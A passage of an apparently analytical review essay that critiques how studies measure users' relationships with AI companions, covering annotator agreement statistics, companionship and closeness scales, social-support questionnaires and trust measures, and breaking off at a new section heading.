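Agarwal and colleagues print Deri and colleagues' definitions of the ten dimensions, but they prompted the model with different ones, which they give in their appendix. Support originally meant that one or both parties help the other, but the prompt defines it as the AI companion giving aid and companionship to the human. The prompt also limits power to the companion's power over the human, although the original definition allowed either party to influence the other.

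Under the new definitions, a user who comforts a companion that seems sad is not giving support, and one who rewrites its personality or threatens to delete it has no power. Tschopp and colleagues found that people saw themselves mainly as giving orders to their assistants, but this method could not have detected the same pattern among companion users. The 10% for guardians is the share of exchanges in which the companion seemed to control the user, and does not measure how unequal the relationship was.

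Two of the prompt's examples also fit its definitions poorly. The prompt defines trust as the human's willingness to rely on the companion, but its example is the companion's own assurance that it is "always just a whisper away". It defines identity as belonging to the same group, but its example is a user who waited until the companion had a good grasp of the user's personality and needs, which is closer to feeling understood. If the model followed these examples, the 19% for twins may be a poor measure of shared group membership.

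### Signs of addiction by role

Agarwal and colleagues used a well-known model by the psychologist Mark Griffiths for the addiction signs. Its six components are salience (the activity dominates a person's life), mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict with other parts of life, and relapse. Agarwal and colleagues renamed most of these. Salience became "temperament modification", conflict became "life disruption", and tolerance became "attachment to chatbot".

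Tolerance means needing more of something to get the same effect, as with alcohol. Attachment, by contrast, means turning to a particular partner for comfort and security, and being distressed when separated from them. A widow who talks to the same companion for half an hour every evening may be strongly attached without any tolerance. The prompt keeps the definition of tolerance, but its example is someone who "got so attached to him and talked to him every day". The 15% for romantic partners might therefore reflect growing use, affection or a daily habit. Distress at separation, which is part of attachment, is counted under withdrawal.

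Mood modification was the most common sign of addiction in every role. The prompt defines it as using the companion to regulate emotions, for instance by seeking comfort, which people also do with friends and music. It overlaps heavily with support, so cheering someone up will count as both a benefit and a sign of addiction.

The threshold for salience was also low. In one of the paper's examples, a user sends a companion a picture of a burrito and ends up blushing and distracted at work. Agarwal and colleagues count this as both mood modification and salience because they see the chatbot as dominating the person's temperament and routines, but a single episode is weak evidence of that.

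Life disruption was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%) than with friends (17%), which is the most surprising result. One explanation is that companions that give advice do more damage. Another is that people ask for coaching when their work or relationships are already going badly, and the model misclassified these problems as effects of the chatbot. Posts describing a single exchange can't show which explanation is right, and Agarwal and colleagues say that the signs are inferred from narratives, not diagnoses, so I would not use the figures to rank roles by danger.

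### How often readers agree

Applying these dimensions depends on whether readers can recognise them in text. Researchers usually test this by asking several people to label the same passages and comparing their labels. Raw agreement is misleading when a label is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 5% of texts as "trust" at random. Out of 10,000 texts, both would mark about 25 (0.05 × 0.05) and neither would mark about 9,025 (0.95 × 0.95), so they would agree on about 90.5% of the texts. Yet the second annotator would have marked only about 25 of the 500 texts that the first marked.

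Researchers therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example both terms are 0.905, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives 1. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators and Fleiss' kappa is for more. Krippendorff's alpha is similar, but it can also be used when some labels are missing. It is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha.

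Longer lists of labels make raw agreement look even better. Menzner and Leidner (2026) illustrate this in *Multi-Label Agreement* with the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck. People may disagree about which animal it shows, but they all agree that it isn't a horse, a cow or a pig, so every irrelevant animal on the list raises their overall agreement. The same thing happens with ten social dimensions, because most of them are absent from any given sentence.

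Researchers disagree about how to correct for chance. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all texts fall into one category, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) recounts the argument over whether this is a flaw. The statistician Kilem Gwet thinks it is and proposed an alternative, AC1. Others reply that reliability is hard to achieve when nearly all the cases are alike. For rare labels, kappa seems the safer choice, because AC1 would be about 0.90 for the two random annotators described earlier.

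### Why 0.78 and 0.05 can both be right

Agarwal and colleagues report high average agreement on the ten dimensions (Fleiss' kappa of 0.78), based on 40 interactions. Three of six annotators labelled each interaction, and all six had at least a master's degree in computer science or psychology. Even if power were as common throughout the sample as it was among guardians, only about four of the 40 interactions would have contained it. A sample this small can't show that people recognise each dimension reliably, and the paper doesn't report agreement separately for each one.

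The language model matched the annotators' labels with an accuracy of 0.78, but Agarwal and colleagues don't explain how they scored partly correct answers. If they counted each dimension separately, a program that never chose any dimension would score 0.80 on an interaction with two of the ten dimensions, because it would be right about the other eight.

A much larger test gave far worse results. In *P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026), 543 people in Britain and the United States made 28,775 annotations of 6,000 ordinary comments from Instagram, YouTube and Reddit. The table shows the range across the three platforms for each dimension and for the option "other".

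| Label | Krippendorff's alpha | "Pairwise kappa" |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0.32 to 0.44 | 0.57 to 0.89 |
| Knowledge | 0.27 to 0.30 | 0.29 to 0.41 |
| Fun | 0.26 to 0.30 | 0.63 to 0.73 |
| Support | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.19 to 0.55 |
| Romance | 0.12 to 0.18 | 0.84 to 0.94 |
| Status | 0.12 to 0.17 | 0.33 to 0.68 |
| Similarity | 0.12 to 0.15 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Identity | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.38 to 0.57 |
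| Power | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.75 to 0.88 |
| Trust | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Other | −0.01 to 0.02 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

Annotators used the support label 28.4% of the time, with an alpha of 0.23. If one annotator saw support in a comment, the chance that another did too was about 45%. With a kappa of 0.78, it would have been 84%. For trust, agreement was barely better than chance, and dividing the annotators by sex or nationality never raised alpha above 0.09.

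The two studies gave their annotators very different tasks. Agarwal and colleagues showed theirs passages that a model had already picked out as exchanges between a user and a companion, in which it is fairly clear who needs what from whom. Cercas Curry and colleagues showed theirs random comments without the surrounding conversation. Their annotators were members of the public, and the researchers wanted to preserve disagreement, which they regard as a real difference in how people interpret language. In one of their examples, men saw romance and fun in an Instagram comment where women saw status, similarity and fun.

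The low alpha for trust is probably due in part to rarity, since few random comments express trust. Posts about companions may well express it more often. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because conflict had its highest alpha (0.44) on Instagram, where it was less prominent than on the other two platforms. Trust also tended to occur together with support, which suggests that readers have trouble telling them apart.

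Other studies fall between these extremes. Choi and colleagues, whose software many later researchers have used, obtained a kappa of 0.45 using a version of the statistic that allows several labels. They calculated it only on test sentences adapted from the examples in the instructions, which should have been easy to label. The annotators reached no consensus on any dimension for 41% of all the sentences.

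For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) gave annotators the narrower task of deciding whether a Reddit post expressed trust in generative AI, distrust, both or neither. Five people labelled each post. The researchers discarded posts on which fewer than three agreed, and Fleiss' kappa for the rest was 0.42. They also report 77% average agreement, which matches the average share of annotators who chose the most common label for a post. Because of the discarded posts, that share could not be below 60%. Two annotators picked at random agreed at most 62% of the time. Naming the trusted party and asking only about trust therefore seems to help, but readers still disagree often.

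### What the "pairwise kappa" measures

Cercas Curry and colleagues put the pairwise figures in the main text and alpha in an appendix. Someone who read only the main text would think people agree almost perfectly about romance. Both statistics correct for chance, so they should be similar on the same labels, but for "other", one is close to 1 and the second is close to 0.

The likely cause is pairs of annotators who never used a label. Each person saw only about 50 of the 6,000 comments, so two people may have had just a few in common. If neither marked any of those as romance, their observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 1, so kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. Software has to substitute a value, and the *cohen_kappa_score* function in the Python library scikit-learn has a setting for this. Counting such pairs as perfect agreement would raise the average most for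 the rarest labels.

The figures fit this explanation, though the researchers don't say how they handled these pairs or which software they used. On Instagram, where support was among the most common labels, its pairwise kappa (0.19) and alpha (0.20) were nearly the same. The two measures differ most for "other", romance, power and trust, all of which were rare. Until the researchers explain the calculation, alpha is the better guide, and the pairwise figures are not evidence that people can reliably recognise romance or trust.

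### Trust in the text and trust in the user

Text from chatbots adds another problem, because language models often use wording that software labels as trust. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had three models write counter-arguments to posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, then ran the classifiers of Choi and colleagues on these replies. Nearly all of them received the trust label, often because they began with phrases like the one in the paper's title. Among human replies that had changed someone's mind, trust was the second least common of the nine dimensions tested.

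The models were old ones (Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5), and current models may write differently. But the trust label would be questionable with newer models too. Choi and colleagues define trust as willingness to rely on another's actions or judgement. "I understand your perspective" is a courtesy that a person could offer just before explaining why the other is wrong. If it expresses trust at all, it expresses the speaker's trust in the listener, so a chatbot saying it would not show that the user trusts the chatbot.

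Dönmez and Falenska also did not measure whether the phrase made anyone trust the model. They asked crowdworkers which of two arguments was more likely to change the original poster's view, and the majority chose the one by GPT-3.5 in 83 of 100 cases. The preference was about as strong when the human argument relied on trust as when it relied on knowledge. People may have found the model persuasive for other reasons, and finding an argument persuasive is different from being willing to depend on its author.

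This matters for studies of AI companions because users often quote their companions. A post that quotes a companion's promise to always be there could receive the trust label even if the user then complains that the promise was false. If an update made the companion more effusive, more posts could receive the label even if users trusted the companion no more than before. Researchers could avoid some of these errors by separating the user's words from the companion's. But even the user's own words are an incomplete record, because someone may rely completely on a companion and never say so.

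### Whether anyone has asked about all ten

No published study appears to have asked users of AI companions to rate their own bond on all ten dimensions, and none appears to have repeated the relational-models survey with them. The existing evidence comes from a survey of voice-assistant users and a model-based analysis of Reddit posts.

The closest comparison between text and people's own descriptions concerns human ties on Twitter. Choi and colleagues tried to predict the first dimension that players of the Tinghy game chose for a contact, using the messages between player and contact. With at least 20 messages, their software predicted conflict and status best, with AUCs above 0.8, followed by power, support and romance, with AUCs above 0.7. Trust was not among these five, so text carries some information about how people perceive a tie, but less about trust than about these other dimensions.

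Researchers could ask companion users directly instead of having outsiders guess, but they would first need to refine the definitions. Support, power, status and trust can each go from companion to user or from user to companion, and a user who feels looked after by a companion may not feel responsible for it. Identity is harder to define because it is unclear what community a person and a chatbot would both belong to.

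## Companionship, closeness and social support

Psychologists who study human relationships measure companionship, closeness and support separately because a relationship can have one without the others. A sister who lives abroad can be very close but rarely keep one company, a regular chess opponent can be good company without knowing one's troubles, and a good doctor can be a great support without being a friend. Researchers have built or adapted instruments to measure each of these with AI, but it is less clear that users make the same distinctions about a chatbot.

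### One kind of companionship or two

The two factors of Banks's Machine Companionship Scale are easiest to understand from their highest-loading items. For Eudaimonic Exchange, these are "is a purposeful exchange" (0.84) and "makes me better" (0.81). For Connective Coordination, they are "involves just being in each other's presence" (0.86) and "means focusing on one another" (0.85). Someone who rehearses job interviews with ChatGPT would probably score high on Eudaimonic Exchange. Someone who leaves a companion app open for company while cooking would score high on Connective Coordination and might find the item about purpose odd. The 467 users averaged 5.32 out of 7 on Eudaimonic Exchange and 4.25 on Connective Coordination.

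In practice, most users who score high on one factor also score high on the other. Their scores correlated at 0.70, and the true figure is probably higher, because random error in people's answers pulls the correlation between two scales towards zero. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (here the omegas) estimates what the correlation would be without that error:

0.702 / √(0.93 × 0.92) = 0.76

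This is almost the same as the 0.77 in the confirmatory sample, which needs no correction because confirmatory factor analysis estimates the correlation between the factors themselves.

If scores are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.76 means that about 23% of users are above average on one factor and below average on the other. If the factors were unrelated, the figure would be 50%. A single companionship score would therefore describe most users fairly well but misrepresent a sizeable minority.

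The two factors are closely related, and the item "is a strong bond", the closest to a direct question about the bond, reflects both. It belongs to Connective Coordination, but its loading of 0.64 accounts for only about 40% of its variation, while the two factors together account for 78%.

The best argument for keeping the two factors separate is that they relate to different beliefs and feelings about the companion. Among users with equal scores on Eudaimonic Exchange, those who scored higher on Connective Coordination were much more likely to think that their companion could feel (a standardised coefficient of 0.66). Eudaimonic Exchange was not linked to this belief (−0.09). It was linked to pleasant feelings about the companion (0.48), but Connective Coordination was not (0.06).

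Some of the other contrasts between the factors changed in the confirmatory sample:

- **Relatedness.** At first only Connective Coordination went with feeling close to and cared for by others. In the confirmatory sample both factors did.
- **Belief that the companion can think and plan.** At first both factors went with this belief, but later Connective Coordination did not.
- **Platform.** Users of general-purpose chatbots initially scored higher on Eudaimonic Exchange than users of companion apps (5.44 against 4.93), a difference that later disappeared.
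- **Loneliness.** Users high on Eudaimonic Exchange were at first slightly less lonely (−0.17). In the confirmatory sample neither factor had any link with loneliness.

Even in the original sample, the two factors together explained only 1.6% of the variation in loneliness. But that sample alone could have supported a claim that AI companionship is associated with less loneliness.

An experiment that changed ratings on one factor without changing the other would be stronger evidence for two dimensions. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, tried this with 46 people recruited at places such as fairs, shops and a museum. Each person read a description of a Replika character called Jackie that presented it as either a program without a mind or one with a "deep mind and emotion". They then chatted with Jackie for 15 minutes and rated its potential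 as a companion on a reworded version of the scale. People who had read that Jackie had a mind gave higher ratings for Connective Coordination (p = 0.04), but not clearly higher ratings for Eudaimonic Exchange (p = 0.57).

This is suggestive at most, because one significant and one non-significant result do not show that the two effects differ, and Banks and Li report no direct test of the difference. The descriptions also made no detectable difference to people's own accounts of whether Jackie seemed to have a mind (p = 0.75), although many were unsure what to say. The reported effect of 0.42 points is also inconsistent with its p-value of 0.04, which would require a difference of about 0.85 with 23 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.40. Although nearly everyone in this study was new to AI companions, the two factors correlated at 0.78, as highly as among established users.

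### Useful company

Unlike Eudaimonic Exchange, which rose with interest in the companion's usefulness (0.78), Connective Coordination seemed to behave as Banks had expected of companionship, with a coefficient of −0.16 for utilitarian motives. But this coefficient only compares users who have the same score on Eudaimonic Exchange. The plain correlation follows from the published figures:

−0.16 + (0.70 × 0.78) = 0.39

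Users who felt more strongly that they were together with their companion were generally more interested in its usefulness. The association is negative only after controlling for the other factor, on which most of these users also scored high.

The same caution applies to the two templates of companionship that Banks proposed. They come from canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of one set of measures and a weighted sum of another that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first. Here, one set was the two companionship factors and the other was nine measures such as utilitarian motives, perceived mind and closeness.

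The strongest pair gave positive weights to both companionship factors. Banks calls this pattern *socioinstrumental*, meaning that the companion is both good company and useful. The other pair gave Connective Coordination a weight of 1.37 and Eudaimonic Exchange a weight of −1.20, so it is roughly the first score minus the second. Users with a large difference tended to think the companion could feel, see it as part of themselves and care less about its usefulness. Banks calls this pattern *autotelic* (valuing the connection for its own sake).

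Because there are only two factors on one side, the method always produces two patterns. If the main pattern combines the factors, the other has to contrast them. Both patterns were statistically significant and partly reappeared in the confirmatory sample, so the contrast is probably real. But the method does not sort people into groups, so the result does not show that some users have an autotelic bond and others a socioinstrumental one.

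Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, did look for groups among the same 467 users. They used latent profile analysis, which assumes that a sample contains several groups with different average scores, and estimates those averages and how likely each person is to belong to each group. They settled on five groups, which the table lists from least to most companionable, with average scores out of 7.

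| Profile | Share (approximate number) | Eudaimonic Exchange | Connective Coordination | Utilitarian motives | Belief that it can feel | Overlap with self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% (39) | 3.28 | 1.57 | 4.56 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% (127) | 4.76 | 2.87 | 5.40 | 1.69 | 2.28 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% (104) | 4.90 | 4.28 | 5.21 | 3.43 | 3.38 |
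| Intimate-casual | 35.9% (168) | 6.19 | 5.46 | 6.23 | 3.36 | 4.58 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% (30) | 6.95 | 6.69 | 6.95 | 3.94 | 5.69 |

None of these groups fits the autotelic template. The users with the strongest sense of togetherness were also the most interested in usefulness. The neutral-utilitarian group comes closest. It is average on Connective Coordination, slightly below average on Eudaimonic Exchange and utilitarian motives, and above average in believing that the companion can feel. But its members are lukewarm about nearly everything, which does not amount to valuing a bond for its own sake.

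The number of groups is partly a judgment call. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard measure that balances fit against complexity, was about 200 points better for six groups than for five, and a gap of 10 is usually considered large. Sahandi and Banks chose five because the sixth group only split existing ones and added no new pattern. The method also tends to divide people into groups even when the underlying quantity is continuous. The five groups come in almost the same order on every measure, and Sahandi and Banks interpret them as points on a continuum. This favours treating companionship as mainly one dimension, with the two factors as a refinement.

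They also conclude that people can have deep companionship with an AI without attributing a mind to it, since no group averaged above the midpoint of 4 on whether the companion can feel. This seems too strong. An average of 3.94 may reflect people who were undecided, or a mix of believers and sceptics, rather than general disbelief in the companion's feelings. The more companionable groups also generally believed more strongly that it has feelings.

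The intimate-bonded group is small, and its scores are so close to the maximum that some members may have chosen the highest answer throughout. Such people are hard to detect because the companionship scale has no reverse-scored items. However, the group's middling answers about feelings count against this explanation for the group as a whole.

### What overlapping circles mean

The most common quick measure of closeness is the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, which Aron, Aron and Smollan published in 1992. It uses diagrams instead of statements to agree with. People see seven pairs of circles labelled "self" and "other", ranging from separate or barely touching to almost coinciding, and choose the pair that best represents the relationship. The idea comes from self-expansion theory, according to which people in close relationships begin to treat the other person's resources, perspectives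 and identities as partly their own.

For AI companions, the circles avoid words such as "friend" that change users' answers. They also seem to capture much of what Banks calls Connective Coordination. The published coefficients imply that Connective Coordination correlated at about 0.66 with the overlap of the circles, nearly as highly as with Eudaimonic Exchange. Connective Coordination may therefore largely measure closeness, while Eudaimonic Exchange adds how rewarding and useful the user finds the relationship.

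Researchers can't calculate internal consistency for a single-item scale, and one careless click can change the whole score. He, Lee and Yao (2026), in *Beyond Overlap*, therefore developed the Inclusion of AI in Self scale, which has four pictures adapted from a scale about people's relationship with nature. People indicate how much the circles for "me" and "AI" overlap, how far apart they are, how near AI is to the centre of the self, and how big AI's circle is.

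The four items formed a single factor in samples of 195 Chinese students and 513 Chinese employees, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.82 in both. Scores were fairly stable over two weeks, correlating at 0.79 among another 30 students and 0.83 among another 30 employees. The fit was less clear in another sample of 240 people (CFI of 0.98 but RMSEA of 0.10). He and colleagues point out that RMSEA can exaggerate misfit in a model this small.

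They also report that the four pictures together predict related measures better than the overlap picture alone. Among students, for example, the overlap picture explained 13% of the variation in dependence on chatbots and all four explained 21%. However, four items measure with less error than one. The items correlate at 0.53 on average, so one item has a reliability of roughly 0.53 and four have 0.82. Even if all four measured exactly the same thing, together they should explain about one and a half times as much variation as one item. Most of the reported gains are around that size, so the new scale is more precise but may not cover anything that the overlap picture missed.

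The meaning of the circles is harder to establish. He and colleagues interviewed ten people, who associated the size of AI's circle with its influence on them, distance between the circles with intimacy and ease of access, and overlap with AI becoming part of their thinking. Intimacy and influence usually go together in a relationship with a wife or brother, but they may not with software. A programmer who writes all their code with AI might choose heavily overlapping circles because they rely on it for half their thinking, yet feel no fondness for it. A user who has trained a companion to echo their opinions might choose the same picture because the two seem alike. Someone else might choose it because they have told the companion their secrets.

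The scores give some evidence for this worry. The students averaged 4.80 on the overlap picture and the employees 4.88, while Sahandi and Banks report an average of 3.46 for people who use AI socially and rated a named companion. The samples differ in country and recruitment, and the pictures may not be identical, so the gap could have several causes. But it would be strange if ordinary students and office workers felt closer to AI in general than these users felt to a companion they had named.

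Inclusion of AI in the self also correlated more strongly with students' confidence in using AI (0.63) than with their attachment to it (0.47). Its highest correlation was with "AI identity", or seeing one's use of AI as part of who one is. This correlation reached 0.81 among employees, so the two scales failed one common test of whether they are distinct, though they passed others. A high inclusion score is therefore poor evidence of an emotional bond. Researchers who use the circles with companion users could ask them to rate the companion by name and explain their choice in a sentence.

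### Kinds of support

Companionship is about being together, whereas support is about help. *Emotional support* includes comfort and encouragement, and many researchers also include esteem, which means making someone feel valued. *Informational support* is advice and explanation. *Practical support*, which psychologists usually call instrumental, is doing things for someone or lending them things. Many scales also count *companionship support*, which means having someone to pass the time with. In one conversation, a chatbot might explain a tenancy agreement (informational), draft a letter to the landlord (practical) and say that anyone would be upset (emotional). The support label that Agarwal and colleagues applied to Reddit posts covers all of these kinds of support.

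It also matters whether people are rating *perceived support*, which usually means the belief that help would be available if needed, or *received support*, which is help that somebody actually gave. A man whose brother would help him in any emergency, but who has never needed help, has a lot of perceived support and may have received very little. For chatbots, perceived support could be a poor measure because almost everyone knows that ChatGPT will answer at any hour. If nearly all users give the top score, the item can't distinguish between them. Received support should vary more, and researchers could check it against chat records.

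Most researchers have adapted a questionnaire about support from people by changing the source of support to AI. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a change. Hu used a 20-item Chinese version of the Online Social Support Scale, with five items each for emotional/esteem support, companionship, information and practical help. The item "People online show concern for me" became "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for."

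The change is sensible because many users would be reluctant to say that software is concerned about them. But it replaces a statement about what other people do with one about how the user feels, and someone can feel cared for even if they believe nobody is caring for them. Hu acknowledges that this is more than a minor rewording.

Three educational psychologists reviewed the adapted items, and 200 students tried them out. In the main study, a four-factor model fitted well (CFI of 0.943, RMSEA of 0.040, SRMR of 0.042), and the total score had an alpha of 0.94. The fit is encouraging, but a four-factor model can fit well even if the factors correlate at 0.9. Hu's main analyses use only the total score, so a student who gets a lot of coursework help and no comfort could score the same as one who gets comfort and no help. Hu says researchers still need to show that the scale measures something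 different from dependence on AI, seeing AI as human, and heavy use.

Students in Hu's study rated how often they had had each experience in the past two months, from never to always. Hu calls the result perceived support, but it is closer to received support as the students remember it. Hu measured support from family and friends with a different questionnaire, about whether that support is available. Because the two scores measure different things, comparing them can't show whether a student gets more support from AI or from people.

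*Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (2026) adapts the same Online Social Support Scale and covers the same four kinds of support. It also separately measures how much real-life support people need, seek and receive. This design is better for comparing AI and real-life support, because someone who receives little support from friends may not want any, or may want it but never ask.

*Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need* uses a narrower adaptation, an emotional-support scale reworded for an AI assistant, with an alpha of 0.93. One item, that the assistant "provides me with encouragement and emotional support", clearly describes emotional support. Another, that it shares personalised examples to offer a different perspective when the user has a problem, could equally describe advice, so a user who finds the assistant informative may score high on emotional support.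 Support also overlaps with attachment, since the AI Attachment Scale has a factor called Emotional Support.

People can also rate how much they want each kind of support, rather than how much they get. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), American adults described a situation on which they wanted advice. The 228 people in the analysis rated the importance of emotional, esteem, informational and certainty support, either from someone close to them or from a chatbot. Those asked about a person also chose a pair of circles to show how close they were to that person, but those asked about a chatbot reported only how often they used AI. The study therefore can't show whether users who feel close to a chatbot want more comfort from it than those who don't.

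### Feeling understood

Help can fail if the person offering it has not understood the problem, so psychologists who study intimacy measure *perceived partner responsiveness*, the feeling that a partner understands, validates and cares about you. They think closeness grows when one person reveals something personal and the other responds in a way that creates this feeling. *Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026) tested whether closeness also grows this way with chatbots.

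In their first experiment, the researchers had 163 people in Italy chat with a chatbot for eight minutes about whatever they liked. The chatbot was instructed to be warm and empathetic, to be factual and avoid emotional language, or to use its default style. People felt closer to the warm version than to the other two and rated it as more empathetic and humanlike. The default version did about as well as the factual one, according to Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*. That result may not apply to other chatbots, whose default styles can be much warmer.

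The second experiment, with 158 people, varied both the chatbot's style and the depth of its questions. Some participants got small talk and others got personal questions adapted from Fast Friends, a procedure psychologists use to create closeness between strangers. The warm style again increased closeness. Deeper questions did not directly increase closeness, but they led people to reveal more about themselves. Those who revealed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it.

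This fits the theory of human intimacy well, but the experimenters controlled only the chatbot's style and questions. Telari and colleagues measured responsiveness and closeness in the same people after a single conversation, so feeling close to the chatbot could also have led people to rate it as more understanding. The effect of the warm style is more secure because participants were assigned to it at random. It also provides some evidence that closeness ratings are valid, since they rose when the chatbot behaved in a way that should increase closeness.

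In the experiments in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), people felt closer to chatbots that were warmer or more competent. Closeness ratings differed by 0.76 between the lowest and highest levels of warmth, and by 0.41 between the lowest and highest levels of competence. Effects were smaller in separate tests of empathy, at 0.27 for responding to feelings and 0.24 for understanding what someone thinks. Usefulness thus seems to contribute to closeness itself, as well as to Eudaimonic Exchange.

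Experiments have produced different results on how much it matters whether people think their partner is a machine. Folk, Yu and Dunn, in *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human. How they felt afterwards depended on how supportive the partner was, not on whether they thought it was human. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than human partners, but only when the researchers labelled it human.

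The two results may be compatible, because people can feel good after sharing news without feeling close to whoever heard it. A label that lowers closeness would matter most in comparisons between human and AI partners, where a chatbot's lower score could reflect what people think of AI as well as how well it responded. It matters less when comparing companion users with each other, since nearly all of them know they are talking to a machine.

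## Trust

Someone who says they trust an AI companion could mean at least four things. They may believe its answers are accurate, be willing to act on them (by taking a medicine it has called safe, for instance), feel able to tell it secrets, or believe it cares about them. These tend to go together in a good marriage, but with a chatbot a person can easily have one without the others. A man might tell his companion about an affair that nobody else knows of and still check everything it says about tax.

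Sociologists often describe trust as letting one's fortunes depend on what someone else does. Acting on advice and confiding secrets both fit this description, because the user can get hurt. Believing an answer carries no risk until the user relies on it, and believing that a companion cares carries none by itself. Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, quote a well-known definition by Mayer and colleagues, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of any monitoring or control mechanism". By that standard, a person who checks every answer before using it doesn't trust the chatbot, even if they expect nearly all the answers to be right.

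Trust also depends on the subject. In the British survey by Enock and Margetts, between 63% and 70% of adults trusted the accuracy of chatbots at least somewhat on health, legal matters, elections, climate change and public services. Only 38% trusted it on personal relationships, which many companion users want to talk about. The question "Do you trust AI?" leaves each respondent to decide which subject it covers and what "trust" means.

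### Cognition-based and affect-based trust

Most attempts to divide trust into kinds go back to *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995). It distinguishes cognition-based trust, which rests on evidence that a person is competent and reliable, from affect-based trust, which rests on an emotional bond in which each cares about the other. McAllister wrote six cognition-based items and five affect-based items, which 194 managers and professionals used to describe a colleague. One cognition-based item is "This person approaches his/her job with professionalism and dedication", and one affect-based item begins "We have a sharing relationship". Cronbach's alpha was 0.91 for the cognition-based items and 0.89 for the affect-based items.

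Believing that answers are accurate is clearly cognition-based trust, while confiding and feeling cared for are closer to affect-based trust. Willingness to act could come from either. The affect-based items are hard to apply to a machine because three of the five describe what both partners feel or share. One says that both would feel a sense of loss if they could no longer work together. A user who is sure that software feels nothing would have to disagree with that item, however much they confide in the software.

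Affect-based and cognition-based trust may not be distinct even between people. Legood and colleagues combined the results of 106 studies and found that the two correlated at 0.69 for trust in teammates and 0.77 for trust in leaders, after correcting for measurement error. Both had about the same correlations with job satisfaction, performance and everything else the researchers compared. They also asked 31 experts to classify McAllister's items. The experts rated the affect-based items as emotional only 43% of the time. The clearest exception was the item about loss, at 81%, but missing someone is arguably closer to attachment than to trust. Legood and colleagues conclude that the affect-based scale mostly measures beliefs about the relationship rather than feelings.

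Better evidence for the distinction comes from what each kind of trust leads people to do. The experiments in *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions* varied both kinds of trust in a colleague. High cognition-based trust could mostly make up for low affect-based trust when people decided whether to rely on the colleague, but not when they decided whether to share sensitive information. Two qualities can have different effects even when they are highly correlated.

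Timing may matter too. Legood and colleagues describe a study of new teams in which trust in teammates looked like one dimension after three weeks and two dimensions five weeks later. Most experiments on trust in chatbots last no more than an hour or so, so they could easily miss a distinction that people make after months with a companion.

### Questionnaires about machines

The older questionnaires come from research on automation, such as autopilots and alarm systems. Respondents judge whether a system is reliable or deceptive. Such questions are suitable for measuring trust in a system's accuracy, but they reveal little about a relationship. Tschopp and colleagues gave owners of voice assistants a trust scale of this kind.

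Research on robots added moral trust. Malle and Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust measures it separately from trust in a robot's capability, using words such as "ethical", "principled", "authentic" and "candid". These words seem useful for assessing companions, since a user might think a companion competent but suspect it of flattery.

Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, tested whether moral trust differs from affective trust. They developed a scale on which people place an AI between opposites such as "Incompetent" and "Competent" or "Apathetic" and "Empathetic". They showed 168 people chatbot conversations about a Wi-Fi problem and a personal conflict. The moral items formed a separate factor, but the moral score did not help predict how much people trusted the chatbot overall. This may be because neither conversation seems to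 have given the chatbot much opportunity to betray anyone.

The scale has 18 pairs for cognitive trust and nine for affective trust. The alphas are 0.98 and 0.96, which imply that the items within each set correlate at 0.73 on average. The correlations are high partly because some items, such as "reliable", "dependable" and "consistent", are close to synonyms, and probably also because of what participants rated. The 151 people in the first study rated short descriptions of human or AI agents, such as a study tutor or a self-driving taxi, which the researchers had written to inspire either high or low trust. Ratings of nearly every good quality would therefore rise and fall together. The two factors correlated at 0.78, about as highly as in research on colleagues.

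Shang and colleagues also report a confirmatory factor analysis. Its degrees of freedom imply 33 items, and its RMSEA implies about 300 responses. Both numbers match the first study before the researchers dropped six items. The analysis therefore seems to have reused the first study's sample. If so, it can't confirm the factors.

In one of their tests, which came closer to companionship, 44 people read two mock chats between a chatbot and a user who said they were lonely. One chat was written to inspire much more affective trust than the other. The more caring chat scored 0.95 points higher on affective trust, but also 0.80 points higher on cognitive trust. People may infer competence from kindness, or they may rate a chatbot they like highly on everything.

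Other researchers have reworded questionnaires about people or technology. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) applies items about ability, benevolence and integrity to an AI assistant that helps with a Reddit post. Choung and colleagues started from a similar three-part theory for their 11-item Trust in AI Scale, but merged benevolence and integrity into "human-like trust" and called the rest "functionality trust". *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) also rejected the three-factor version. Two of its benevolence items, that the AI probably cares about our well-being and that it is probably sincerely concerned about users' problems, overlapped too much.

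### The same sentence under different names

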